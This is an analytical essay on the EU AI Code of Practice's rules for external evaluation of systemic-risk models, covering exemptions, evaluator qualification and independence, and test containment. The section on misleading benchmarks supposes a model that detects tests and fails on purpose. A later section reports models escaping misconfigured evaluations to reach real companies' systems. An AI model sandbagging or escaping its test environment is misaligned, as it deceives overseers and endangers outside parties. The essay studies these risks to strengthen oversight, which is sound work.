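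Other companies complained about the Code in broader terms. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* calls the draft rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". Google Germany GmbH lists this paper among its submissions in Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025) and says it went to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025.

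Some commenters outside government did not think the drafts asked too much. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged that big companies could mostly comply with even the most intensive requirements, although he had other reservations. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil-society group, wanted a stricter text. In its comments on the second draft, it counted 30 uses of the phrase "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements and independent evaluation protocols instead. It later complained that the third draft had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act".

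Industry and civil society thus both accused the chairs of departing from the Act, but in opposite directions. Some of the Act's negotiators also worried that the Code was becoming too weak. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about the third draft, objecting that the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary". Their complaint was not about outside evaluation, so it does not settle what the negotiators intended on that point.

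According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the campaign groups Lobbycontrol and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025 about conflicts of interest in the drafting process. They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns.

The chairs answered the charge of overreach mainly in the drafts. In the first, they wrote that the Act had been their principal guide and noted that Article 56(1) also required them to consider international approaches. Their sources included the G7 Code of Conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, two sets of voluntary commitments for AI developers. This answer is reasonable for signatories, because a code that only repeated Article 55 would be useless and a company that signs a code accepts its details. But the chairs had no power to create a new legal duty for companies that did not sign.

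The German digital industry association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler and closer to the text of the Act than the early drafts, but still wanted changes to testing duties it considered very extensive and vaguely worded. MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* reported that Microsoft signed the Code. By signing, Microsoft accepted the duty to use outside evaluators without having to concede that the Act already imposed it.

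### Providers that have not signed

Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has no duty under Appendix 3.5. If it places a systemic-risk model on the EU market, it must still evaluate the model and assess the risks under Article 55. It must also persuade the Commission that its methods are an adequate alternative to the Code.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models and strong chemistry teams. Each tests its model internally for chemical-weapons risk and asks university chemists only to check the marking of the answers. If the first company has signed the Code and neither exemption applies, it has broken its commitment. The second company has not signed, so it can argue that the chemists supplied whatever judgement its own staff lacked, and that recital 114 allows internal testing. The Commission could accept that argument without weakening the Code for signatories.

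A non-signatory could strengthen its case by making its testing team independent of the staff responsible for the launch, setting the tests and pass marks in advance, and letting outsiders reproduce a sample of the results. It could also hire external evaluators on its own terms. None of these steps is compulsory in every case, but a company that took none of them would struggle to explain why its assessment deserved trust.

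In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's. It also told them to expect more requests for information and access, since the AI Office would know less about how they work. A company without outside evaluation would have to explain that gap in the comparison, even though the Act does not expressly require it to follow the Code.

If the explanation did not satisfy the AI Office, officials could ask for test results and other documents. They could then discuss the provider's internal testing with it and, if the information was still insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92. A provider that declined to choose its own outside evaluators could therefore end up with experts chosen by the Commission. The implementing regulation gives the provider a right to object to an expert's independence or competence, but not to pick a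 replacement.

### Fines and restrictions

The Commission may fine a provider for infringing the Act, so a breach of Appendix 3.5 is not in itself a ground for a fine. Even against a signatory, the Commission would have to link the missing evaluation to a breach of Article 55. This would be easier to prove because a signatory that broke its commitment could no longer rely on the Code to show that it had complied on that point. Against a non-signatory, the Commission would have to show why the provider's particular assessment was inadequate without outside evaluators.

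A provider runs a clearer legal risk if it obstructs the investigation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a company can be fined for ignoring a request for information or giving incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could impose these fines without first resolving what recital 114 means.

Fines for all these breaches are capped at 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 200 billion euros, the maximum would be 6 billion. The fine itself depends on the gravity and duration of the breach, among other things, and a provider with a careful internal assessment and a plausible reading of the Act would have good arguments for a fine well below the maximum.

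Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

For a company about to launch a model, a restriction on sales could be more serious than a fine. Under a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office can enforce the Act by requesting measures such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the EU market even before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

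## When does a "similarly safe" model escape the requirement?

A signatory can skip outside evaluation for a systemic risk if its new model poses no more of that risk than a model that already counts as safe. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the signatory chooses a safe reference model and shows that the new model is similarly safe or safer. It does this without advance approval from the AI Office and justifies the result in its Model Report.

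Both steps, like the requirement itself, apply to one risk at a time, so the provider could apparently use a different reference model for each risk.

The comparison also uses a single version of each model. Samwald and colleagues don't specify which versions to choose, but a sensible provider would compare versions of the same kind, such as two helpful-only versions. Otherwise, refusals could make a heavily safeguarded new model look less capable than a helpful-only reference model.

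### Choosing a safe reference model

A model can serve as the reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- Status: it was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- Visibility: the signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies, tools and safeguards.
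- No contrary grounds: there is no other good reason to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The visibility condition excludes most competitors' models. The Code presumes that a signatory has enough visibility into the models it developed. It extends this presumption to another company's model only if the signatory has everything needed for a full risk assessment of that model, including the parameters. A rival of OpenAI or Google can send prompts to their closed models, but it can't examine the parameters, remove the safeguards or read the internal test results.

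The wording leaves some room to show sufficient visibility in another way, but the signatory would have to allow a safety margin for whatever it didn't know. With a closed model, that margin would usually be too wide for the comparison to succeed. A company that has licensed a partner's model and received its parameters and test records is in a better position. A model with downloadable parameters could also serve as the reference, although its developer may not have published the training data or past test results that a full assessment needs.

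### Comparing the new model with the reference

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other good reason to believe that the risk has materially increased.

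The benchmarks can be "light-weight", meaning quick and cheap to run, but they must be at least state of the art. The provider must run them to the Code's usual standards for rigour and elicitation. It can't offset a high score on one test with a low score on another, because the condition covers all of them. But it may disregard a minor increase in capability that causes no material increase in the risk.

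Samwald and colleagues also require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including measurement error, but they don't say how wide. If two models each solve about half of 100 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them is roughly plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a substantial improvement. With 10,000 tasks, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 1.4 points. Comparing the two models task by task usually narrows it further.

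The provider must still evaluate an exempt model itself, because Appendix 3.5 lifts only the duty to use outsiders. METR changed its example framework on this point in November 2025. The August version listed lighter evaluations among the "streamlined" steps that its hypothetical company might take for an exempt model, while the November version lists them among the things that the company "will still" do. If the provider's own evaluations reveal a new danger that the benchmarks missed, the exemption can end, because the provider then has good reason to believe that the risk has increased.

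### A worked comparison

The scores below are invented. A provider released a flagship model after outside evaluators tested it for all four specified risks. It now wants to release a smaller, cheaper model and a successor to the flagship. Each score is the percentage of tasks that the model completed. When the provider repeats a test on the same model, the score typically changes by about one percentage point.

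| Risk | Test | Flagship (reference) | Smaller model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | 62 | 47 | 61 |
| Loss of control | Completing machine-learning projects unaided | 35 | 36 | 49 |
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice networks | 40 | 28 | 58 |
| Harmful manipulation | Changing volunteers' opinions in conversation | 30 | 24 | 30 |

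A real comparison would need more than one test for most risks. A test of laboratory instructions, for example, reveals nothing about nuclear materials.

On these scores, the smaller model has a good case for exemption on every risk except perhaps loss of control, where it scores one point higher than the flagship. That difference could be noise, but the provider must also allow a safety margin, so it should run more tasks before claiming the exemption.

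The smaller model's price could still be a problem. If it costs a tenth as much to run, an attacker can make ten attempts at breaking into a network for the price of one with the flagship. The flagship succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts and the smaller model in 28 per cent. If the smaller model's attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.72^10, or about 96 per cent. Samwald and colleagues list scalability among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a large difference in running costs could rule out the exemption even when the smaller model's scores are all lower.

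The provider's release plans matter as well. If the provider published the smaller model's parameters, anyone could download the model and try to remove its safeguards. A flagship available only through the provider's own servers would then be a poor reference for any kind of misuse.

The successor clearly needs outside evaluators for cyber offence and loss of control. Its score on laboratory instructions is one point below the flagship's, but it is much better at finishing long projects unaided. If it could now guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work, that would be a materially different route to harm, and the provider could not claim the exemption for biological weapons risk either.

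The successor scores the same as the flagship on manipulation. If it remembers users between conversations, a test based on single conversations would miss the most worrying change. A provider should therefore look for new scenarios and known differences before relying on the scores.

A provider that finds out late that its model does not qualify as similarly safe may have to delay the release. If it expected to be exempt, it may have no evaluator ready, and it can't use the exemption for unsuccessful searches because it did not start looking early.

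### When a reference model loses its status

A model's exemption still depends on its reference model after release. If the reference model loses its status, the signatory has six months either to find another suitable reference or to carry out all the work it skipped, including the outside evaluation. For example, a provider that used a partner's model as its reference and later lost access to the partner's records could keep its own model on the market while it looked for another reference.

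The six months are less useful if the reference model turns out to be dangerous. If researchers discover that it can help a novice make a nerve agent, a newer model with the same capabilities probably can too, and the provider would have to reconsider immediately whether the newer model's risks were acceptable.

The Code offers no such grace period when the reference model keeps its status but the newer model proves more capable than the provider thought. METR's November framework explicitly covers this case. Its imaginary company would apply the full framework to the model, without the streamlined steps.

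### Could small increases add up?

Because a provider may disregard minor increases, later models in a series of similar models could score well above the original reference model. For example, a flagship might solve 40 per cent of cyber tasks, and each of the next six models might score two points higher than the one before. If the provider compares each model only with its immediate predecessor and treats two points as minor, all six could be exempt. The sixth would score 52 per cent, and the provider could hardly call that 12-point rise minor if it compared the model directly with the flagship.

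This could happen only if an exempt model can itself become a reference model, which is not entirely clear. A reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full risk assessment. The six-month rule refers to "previously exempted" parts of that assessment, so the AI Office could argue that an exempt model has not completed it. The provider could reply that a model completes the assessment by meeting every requirement that applies to it. The provider's reading seems more natural, since Samwald and colleagues could easily have barred exempt models from serving as references and did not.

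Other rules limit this drift. The provider must still compare every model with its risk tiers, so a slow rise would eventually take a model into a higher tier. The safety margin also helps, because a provider that allowed three points for uncertainty would want a new model to score no more than 37 per cent against a reference of 40, which would leave no room for a series of small increases. But if a provider relied on the allowance for minor increases and kept a small safety margin, its models could still drift a long way between outside evaluations.

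The AI Office could spot the drift by comparing the justifications in successive Model Reports. It would be more reliable to compare every model in the series with the last one that external evaluators had assessed for the risk in question. The Code permits this but doesn't require it.

### Reference models that nobody outside has tested

The exemption's main weakness is its treatment of older models. A model on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference without having had an outside evaluation, a Model Report or a formal finding that its risks were acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) paraphrases the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That is too generous when the reference is one of these older models, because nobody needs to have proved it safe.

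Several well-known models were on the market early enough. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code came out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of systemic-risk models. These models' eligibility doesn't depend on thorough testing by outsiders, though some of them may have had it.

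The AI Act's timetable widens the gap. The European Commission can't enforce the Act's risk-assessment duties for these older models until August 2027, but a provider can already use the models as references.

The third condition for reference models offers some protection, because a provider can't use an older model as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. Those grounds can come from a serious incident, published research or the provider's own monitoring. The condition works better for dangers that show up in ordinary use than for rare catastrophes, since a model could be capable of helping with a biological weapon for years before anyone tried to use it that way. A provider that has never tested for a danger may also have no grounds to suspect it.

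To make the comparison, the provider needs scores for both models on current benchmarks, with good elicitation, so it may discover that the older model is more dangerous than anyone realised in 2025. Even so, the provider has an incentive to test the older model harder than the new one, because a high reference score makes the exemption easier to obtain. Outside evaluators would have no such incentive, but the exemption removes them from the process.

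One argument for the exemption is that a new model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already on the market. This is a good argument when somebody has properly assessed the older model. Otherwise, both models may be dangerous, and an outside evaluation of the new one could have exposed the problem in both.

The weakness matters less each year for flagship models. A new flagship that is much better than a mid-2025 model at cyber-attacks or long autonomous projects will fail the benchmark condition for those risks. Older reference models remain useful for smaller models and for any risk where scores have barely changed, and the Code sets no date on which they stop being eligible. Requiring every reference model to have had at least one outside evaluation for the relevant risk would close the gap, and would add little burden for a family of models that share a reference.

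### The case for sparing low-risk models

The exemption has a sensible purpose, which Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* using Anthropic's models as an example. A company that releases its large Opus model together with the smaller Sonnet and Haiku can concentrate on showing that Opus is safe. If it applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has "very few specific things" left to do for them. Campos slightly overstates how much work this saves, since the company still has to evaluate the smaller models itself.

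Exempting similarly safe models can save evaluators a lot of time. For example, a provider with three models and four specified risks would need 12 outside evaluations. At 20 business days each, these would take evaluation teams 240 days of work. If the two smaller models were exempt for every risk, only four evaluations, or 80 days of work, would remain. Teams could then spend more time on flagship models instead of confirming that weak models are weak. This matters because skilled evaluators are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the field's limited scale may make it hard for signatories to find qualified assessors.

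Samwald and colleagues also make proportionality one of the Code's principles, meaning that scrutiny should match the risk. An exemption for low-risk models follows from this. The exemption may encourage safer design, because a provider could avoid an outside evaluation for biological risk by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data and so keeping its new model's scores down.

These arguments justify exempting a weaker sibling of a model that outsiders have just tested. They give much less support to an exemption based on an older model that no outsider has examined, because there is no earlier external evaluation to duplicate.

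### When benchmark scores mislead

Even with a good reference model, the exemption is only as reliable as the benchmarks. METR cautions in its framework that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity for real-world harm. The exemption also uses cheap benchmarks to decide whether a model needs expensive tests, which exist partly to find what the benchmarks miss.

A benchmark stops being informative once models approach its maximum score, a problem known as saturation. If the reference model solves 97 per cent of the tasks and the new model 98 per cent, the results look almost identical, even though the first might solve 20 per cent of a harder set and the second 55. A test that is far too hard also hides the difference, because both models score close to zero. A provider that relied on either kind of test would struggle to show that the test was "state of the art" for this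 purpose, but the Code doesn't say when a benchmark is too saturated to use.

For some risks, there may be few evaluations on which to compare models. METR's framework lists only two studies as example evaluations for harmful manipulation, one on the persuasiveness of language models and one on AI-generated propaganda. It leaves the description of the manipulation risk tier blank for companies to fill in. Having no relevant benchmarks can't be enough to meet the condition that a model score no higher on all relevant benchmarks, although a very literal reading would allow it. A lack of evidence should widen the safety margin and so make the exemption harder to claim.

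Models that recognise tests create a more serious problem, because the resulting errors make an exemption more likely. Suppose a new model can solve half of a set of cyber tasks, but in half of its attempts it realises it is being tested and fails on purpose. It would score 25 per cent. A less capable reference model that always tried its best might score 30 per cent, so the new model would wrongly appear safer. Campos warned that this kind of awareness "could drastically undermine the value of evaluations".

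The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires elicitation that guards against sandbagging, and it lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider that knows its new model is much better at recognising tests should therefore treat this as a relevant difference between the models, at least for loss of control. It should also doubt low scores for the other risks. However, the third condition covers only "known" differences, and a developer may not notice any if the model hides its abilities well. Outside evaluators could be fooled too, but their tests would be less familiar to the model, and they would have less reason to welcome a low score.

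### Use of the exemption

It is not publicly clear whether any signatory has used the exemption. METR's framework shows only how a company might write it into its procedures. Providers send their justifications to the AI Office in confidence and, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a similarly safe or safer model. A provider could therefore use the exemption without the public learning of it.

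Published model documentation may not show whether a company used this exemption. If a company describes no outside evaluation for a particular risk, it may have relied on the exemption, failed to find an evaluator or left the evaluation out of its public account. The AI Office can use the Model Reports to tell these cases apart. It could publish the number of exemptions claimed for each risk, and the share that relied on models that predate the Code, without revealing any company's secrets.

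## Who counts as a qualified and independent evaluator?

If neither exemption applies, the provider has to find evaluators who are both "adequately qualified" and independent. The Code does not set up an authority to license them. The provider judges the candidates itself and explains its choice to the AI Office in the Model Report, usually after the evaluation is over. The Code's Appendix 3.5 lists the qualifications, and its glossary defines independence. In 2026 the AI Office began work on a way to score evaluators against both.

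### The qualification requirements

Samwald and colleagues set three requirements for an outside evaluator:

- Expertise: it has significant knowledge of the systemic risk in question, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models.
- Information security: it has appropriate internal and external security protocols in place.
- Confidentiality: it has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

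Few individuals have both kinds of expertise. A virologist may know where a novice would go wrong in culturing a pathogen, but not how to get the best performance out of a model. A machine-learning engineer may have the opposite problem. Appendix 3.4, which covers evaluation teams in general, avoids this difficulty because it applies to the combined expertise of the team. An outside firm could therefore pair two engineers with a virologist, but it would need a different specialist to evaluate nuclear risk.

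Appendix 3.4 also lists "indicative qualifications" for team members:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a published method of evaluating models for the risk, which other researchers have peer-reviewed or widely use
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge

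These are alternatives and only indicative, so a team could in principle qualify without meeting any of them. Accepting equivalent experience partly addresses Microsoft's objection that formal criteria could exclude capable people with unusual backgrounds. The allowance for new fields is likely to matter most for loss of control, where few people can have had long careers.

A more serious weakness of the list is that none of the qualifications measures whether a person's earlier evaluations were right. Evaluators themselves have few chances to find out. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and former vice-chair of the Code, told NPR that people have not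 yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. An evaluator could therefore make the same mistake for three years without discovering it. The AI Office could learn more by giving candidates a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

The Code names no certificate or technical standard for information security, so what counts as "appropriate" security has to depend on what the evaluator holds. A firm that reaches the model through the provider's servers mainly has to protect its test questions and its records of dangerous answers. If the firm keeps a copy of the model's parameters on its own machines, the provider's defences no longer protect that copy, and the firm would need to withstand the same attackers that the provider has to plan for, including a team of ten professionals with a million-euro budget.

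Outside evaluators may also have to pass a background check. Providers must check employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased parameters, and Appendix 3.5 keeps this duty in place for evaluators. The checks make sense for anyone who could steal a model, but they also give the provider some say over who does the testing. A researcher the provider turns away has no appeal under Appendix 3.5.

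The confidentiality requirement protects commercial information, such as an unannounced product or details of how the provider trained the model, and it applies only if the evaluator needs to see such information. It does not by itself make every finding about the model confidential.

### The definition of independence

Under the Code's glossary, an "independent external" evaluator is a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory, or on its subsidiaries or associates, for money, operations or management. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so the evaluator needs at least a contract that protects its judgement and a policy on conflicts of interest.

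Samwald and colleagues do not define the three forms of dependence. An evaluator would depend on the provider financially, for example, if it could not stay in business without the provider's fees. Dependence would be managerial if one of the provider's executives ran the evaluator's board, and operational if the evaluator could not do its work without engineers on loan from the provider.

Financial dependence is the hardest to judge. The more sensible reading of "no" financial dependence is that an evaluator may be paid as long as it could afford to lose the client. A very strict reading might disqualify everyone who accepts a fee, leaving only volunteers and publicly or charitably funded bodies. An evaluator with an annual income of 10 million euros can deliver bad news to a provider that pays it 300,000 euros and stay in business, but probably can't if the provider pays it 6 million. The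 glossary sets no threshold between these shares, 3 and 60 per cent of income, at which an evaluator stops being independent, and even an evaluator near the bottom of that range may hope for repeat work.

The definition leaves other gaps:

- Past ties: it sets no waiting period, so a researcher could leave the provider in March and evaluate its model in April.
- Personal ties: an organisation may have no dependence on the provider while the person leading the evaluation owns shares in it. The conflict-of-interest policy has to catch this.
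- Parent companies: the definition covers subsidiaries and associates but does not name a company that owns the provider, though "associates" might include one.
- Rivals: a competing AI developer does not depend on the provider, so it could qualify despite having an obvious interest in an unfavourable result.

Other standards for AI evaluators and experts close some of these gaps. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an industry group's open letter with more than 100 signatories, concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would exclude any organisation that a frontier AI company owns or governs, including a rival's subsidiary, and bar payment that depends on the findings. The European Commission (2025) similarly required candidates for its scientific panel of experts, which advises the AI Office, to be independent of every AI provider, both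 when they applied and throughout their term.

| Who the standard covers | Source | Relationships that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators engaged by a signatory | Samwald and colleagues | Dependence on that signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates |
| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | AI Evaluator Forum | Ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, other significant business with them, and pay that depends on the findings |
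| Members of the scientific panel | European Commission | Ties to any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models |
| Experts who evaluate models for the Commission | Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months |

The Code's narrower definition allows a specialist firm to work for several AI companies, which it may need to do to avoid depending on one of them. A rule against all ties to the industry would disqualify such a firm. The other standards suit people who advise or act for a regulator, although even for these roles the Future of Life Institute (2026) asked the Commission to strengthen the independence criteria in its draft regulation. But keeping specialist firms eligible doesn't justify letting a direct competitor act as evaluator, or letting someone assess a former employer's model a month after leaving.

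### The AI Office's scoring proposal

In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to help it decide what evaluators should have to show before providers engage them. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations, a record of influential work on AI governance with a focus on systemic-risk evaluation, or both. The Office selected 20 organisations for an online workshop on 15 July, and experts from 19 of them attended.

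The Office presented a proposal for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence, and published a written report on 21 October. In its summary of the report, the European Commission describes a good evaluator as having domain expertise and the skills to assess systemic risk, and as being free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The summary includes no scores or pass marks.

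The Office's test of "influence" differs from the Code's test of "dependence". A large testing company might earn only 1 per cent of its income from a provider but let the provider choose the tasks and edit the conclusions. The provider would then be influencing the company's work even though the company does not depend on it. The Code's requirement that evaluators be free from control should also cover this case, but the Office's wording makes it clearer that financial independence does not prove an evaluator is independent.

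Participants' feedback was positive overall, though they raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, for which the Code gives no figures. The Office replied at the workshop and in the written report. It says the report reflects its current views, which may change as AI evaluation develops.

Some basic questions were still open in late November. In its *Call for participants* for a further workshop in January 2027, the European Commission treats the July criteria as a "baseline" and asks what more evaluators embedded inside AI companies should have to show. It also asks how to credit work that confidentiality agreements keep from the public, whether to create public tiers of evaluators, and who could grade them. The question about confidential work also matters for ordinary external evaluators, since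 a firm that has tested ten models confidentially may look less experienced than one that has published a single paper.

Any scoring system will have to rate an evaluator's qualification separately for each risk and its independence separately for each provider, because a single overall grade would hide the differences that matter most. An organisation that tests for all four specified risks and wants to work for five providers would need four qualification scores and five independence scores.

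Because the Code requires qualification and independence separately, a scoring system faithful to it would set a minimum for each instead of relying on their average. With an average, expertise could make up for a lack of independence. A hypothetical evaluator that scores 9 out of 10 for qualification and 3 for independence has the same average as one that scores 6 for each, but the provider may have strong influence over the first.

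The legal force of a score is also uncertain. Appendix 3.5 gives the Office no power to approve or reject an evaluator in advance. Samwald and colleagues say that signatories should interpret the Code in line with AI Office guidance on the AI Act, but a workshop report whose views are open to change may not count as guidance. A provider that engages a low-scoring evaluator could still expect questions when the Office reads its Model Report.

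The Office selected the workshop's participants partly for their experience in running evaluations, so some of them probably hope to be hired under the criteria they discussed. They know best what the work involves, but they also stand to gain from criteria that reward their own credentials and keep newcomers out. The Office should therefore not rely on them alone to set the minimum standards.

The think tank interface has proposed that the Office go further and accredit evaluators for competence, independence and organisational integrity. This would spare each provider its own checks and give the Office a say before the evaluation takes place. Accreditation would work well for security and expertise, which change slowly, but less well for financial independence, which one large new contract could undo.

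Membership of the AI Office's Network of Evaluators doesn't prove that an evaluator meets the Code's requirements, because people and organisations joined by taking part in one of two workshops and agreeing to be members. The European Commission says the network grew out of the first workshop, held in December 2024 with more than 70 organisations. The second took place in April 2025.

### Applying the criteria to four candidates

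A non-profit evaluator can depend on a provider as much as a company can, so its donors, free computing credits and borrowed staff all matter. Suppose a charity gets half its budget from a wealthy donor whose fortune is in the provider's shares. The donation may fall outside the Code's definition because the charity does not depend on the provider itself, yet a damaging report could cost the donor a lot of money. The charity should disclose the donation and keep the donor away from the work. A non-profit also needs the right expertise. Redwood Research, for example, is an obvious candidate to test for loss of control, but it would have to add specialists before testing for chemical weapons risks.

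Commercial testing firms are likely to be strongest on cyber offence, because companies already pay people to break into their networks. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the AI Office has chosen a consortium of the consultancies Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory to support its work on cyber risks from advanced models. Capgemini will develop evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand. A firm with experience in testing networks could plausibly meet the expertise requirement for cyber offence if it had also evaluated models.

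A large consultancy's other work raises a harder question. If it also earned substantial fees by installing the provider's models for corporate clients, an unfavourable evaluation could damage both its evaluation and installation businesses. The Code would disqualify it only if that income made it dependent on the provider or gave the provider control, while the AI Evaluator Forum would bar any "other significant commercial business". A firm that also works for the AI Office could end up checking its own work if a provider hired it to evaluate a model and the Office later asked it to assess the same one. The Code's definition doesn't address this conflict because it covers only ties to the provider.

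A university group can usually show its expertise through doctorates and peer-reviewed papers, and it may have designed a widely used benchmark. Information security is more likely to be a problem. A department with shared computers and a new intake of students each year may be fit to test a model through the provider's servers, but not to store its parameters. Academics also need to publish, so they should settle the confidentiality terms before they begin. The university should also check each team member for ties to the provider, because a large university budget does not make the team independent if the professor in charge works for the provider one day a week.

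Government institutes have the strongest claim to financial independence, since taxpayers fund them. They can also give staff security clearances, which matter for nuclear risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to an international network of public institutes that also includes the EU. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network has completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities, make results comparable and keep proper logs. An institute that helps write such guidance should have little trouble showing technical skill.

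The Code's criteria don't require an evaluator to be European or private, so AISI could qualify. But the definition of independence doesn't cover political pressure. A government may want the provider to build a data centre in its country, or may be one of the provider's largest customers. Public-records laws may also limit what a government institute can promise to keep secret. A provider that chose such an institute would need to ask about these matters, even though the institute would easily pass a test of financial independence from the provider.

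### Keeping a model inside its test

An expert, discreet and independent evaluator can still cause harm through a badly built test. In 2026, misconfigured evaluations allowed models to reach the systems of real companies. NPR reports that AI systems repeatedly acted improperly or in ways their developers did not expect that year. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that they were expanding their work with third-party evaluators.

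A small error can cause such an incident. An evaluator might tell a model that every machine it can reach is a practice target, but forget to cut off its internet access. The model could then attack a stranger's computer while following its instructions exactly.

The qualification criteria cover this danger only indirectly. Information security usually means protecting secrets and keeping intruders out. It doesn't include containment, which means protecting everyone else from the model, so a firm could encrypt every file, vet every employee and still run a test with an open connection. The requirement that evaluators be technically skilled and experienced is more relevant, because those skills include building a closed test. But none of the indicative qualifications mentions this, and a doctorate in computer security doesn't show that someone can contain an autonomous model.

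Other parts of the Code help somewhat. Appendix 4.4 calls for sandboxes (closed computing environments such as virtual machines), but the duty falls on the provider, and the stated aim is to stop a model from copying itself out. That aim does not cover a model that attacks an outside company without copying itself out, although the same sandbox might stop the attack. Appendix 3.4 also requires providers to put appropriate security measures in place when they give evaluators deeper access, but the risk it mentions is to the model's security.

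The Code's standards require evaluators to test a helpful-only version of the model with powerful tools in a realistic setting. A real attacker can download software during an operation, so a model cut off from the internet may perform worse than it would in practice. Evaluators can reduce this problem by copying the public software the model is likely to need into the closed network, but that takes more work than leaving the connection open, and the copy will never be complete.

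The rule against storing or analysing an evaluator's test data without permission keeps the provider from learning the test questions, but it could also keep the provider from noticing that its model has left the practice network. The provider and the evaluator could agree on a narrow exception, such as an automatic alarm that monitors the model's network connections but not the content of the test.

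The AI Office could add containment to its scoring system as a separate criterion. It might ask an evaluator to list the permitted targets, block all other connections by default, try to break out with ordinary software before using the model, and have someone on duty who can stop the test. A candidate could demonstrate this in a day or two, and the Office would learn more about safety from it than from another credential on a CV. The topics that AISI lists from the international network's first guidance do not include containment, but it would fit into the network's planned work on models that act autonomously.

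Evaluators and providers need to agree on what happens if a model escapes the test environment. Under the Code, a provider must send an initial report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The evaluator has no such duty, so the contract should require it to tell the provider immediately. The contract should also specify which of them will warn the company whose systems the model has entered.

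## How independent are evaluators who rely on the provider?

An evaluator can meet the Code's definition of independence and still have good reasons to keep a provider happy. Much of the pressure comes from the ordinary steps of arranging an evaluation, most of which the provider controls.

### How an evaluation creates pressure

The provider chooses the evaluator. Its choice can favour lenient firms even if every firm is honest, because experts differ in how much evidence they want before they call a model dangerous. A provider that has read the firms' earlier reports can pick the one that wants the most evidence.

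The provider and the evaluator agree on the scope and any fee. Suppose the provider asks a firm to test whether a model can find software flaws, but not whether it can carry out a whole attack on its own. The firm's report could be accurate and still miss the main danger.

During an evaluation, the firm relies on the provider for the helpful-only version, enough computing power and answers to its questions. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have to rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

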